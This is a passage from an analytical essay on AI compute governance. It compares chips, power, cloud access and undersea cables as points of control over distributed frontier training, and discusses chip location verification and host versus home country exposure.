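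Mueller takes the most sceptical view, calling AI computing "just distributed computing" in a quotation included in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. He argues that governing it as a general capability would require total control over the world's computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best. His argument is persuasive for volunteers with ordinary machines but less so for frontier training, where a single run may need hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Still, the review that quotes him warns that frontier training could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed methods keep improving.

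### Cables compared with chips, power and cloud access

| Point of control | Who controls it | What a government can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | States with leverage over chip designers and manufacturers | New computing capacity, in one country or several | Installed chips keep working |
| Power | The host country | All computing at a known site | Some campuses generate their own electricity |
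| Cloud access | Cloud companies and the governments that regulate them | A particular customer's use of rented chips | Does not reach developers that own their chips |
| Cables | States at either end or along the route | Exchanges between sites | Each site can often continue alone |

Chips are the most general point of control, because every training run needs them. Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication training changes how developers use computing power without reducing how much they need. If the method makes a model slightly worse, the developer needs more chips to make up for it. Export controls on chips therefore remain useful even when low-communication training makes controls on bandwidth ineffective.

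Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, while distributed training allows many separate buildings to work as one. Inspectors could begin immediately by counting chips and installing cameras. Later, timing chips' responses to signals from servers around the world could help to verify their locations. A chip that responds within 1 millisecond must be within 100 km of the server by fibre. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip and uses it elsewhere.

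Export controls make this tracking easier by keeping most chips in a few countries, so fewer governments have to cooperate. But the controls work slowly, and refusing new chips does not stop a training run that has already begun.

Cutting off power or cloud access works much faster. A host government can order a campus to shut down. *How to Catch a GPU* treats switching off hardware, with checks that it stays off, as the fallback when inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing. A cloud company can close one customer's account without disturbing the others. For a government with authority over the site or the provider, both options are more complete than interrupting a cable because they stop the computing as well as the exchange of data.

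### Is the host or the home country more exposed?

A US developer with 90% of its chips at home and 10% in Abu Dhabi would lose little if the link between them failed. If it had a complete copy of the model at home, a 30-day outage would delay the training run by at most three days. The United Arab Emirates would lose more if the outage also affected its other traffic, because the Gulf has fewer independent routes than the United States. The country would also depend on American suppliers for new chips and on the developer for its next model.

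The home country is more exposed through the chips and model weights its company has placed abroad than through the cables. The host could seize the chips and, if the run used data parallelism, a complete copy of the unfinished weights, and restoring the cable link wouldn't return them. A developer can limit this risk by keeping most of the chips at home or by using pipeline parallelism, which leaves each site with only some of the model's layers.

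A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia for an entire run is in a different position, because all the computing is abroad and the host country can stop it completely. The data centre's owner can also stop it by ending the contract, and the United States can put pressure on the owner through the supply of chips. Interrupting the cable would have less effect than any of these measures, because the chips could keep training until the link returned.

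European countries could avoid undersea cables by combining sites on the continent, but they would still depend on each other's governments. In *Pooling Europe's compute*, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) examine distributed training as a way around Europe's shortage of power at any single site and its small, scattered stock of chips. They also count political coordination among member states as a bottleneck. If any one of ten equal members withdrew its chips from a pool, the remaining work would take about 11% longer.
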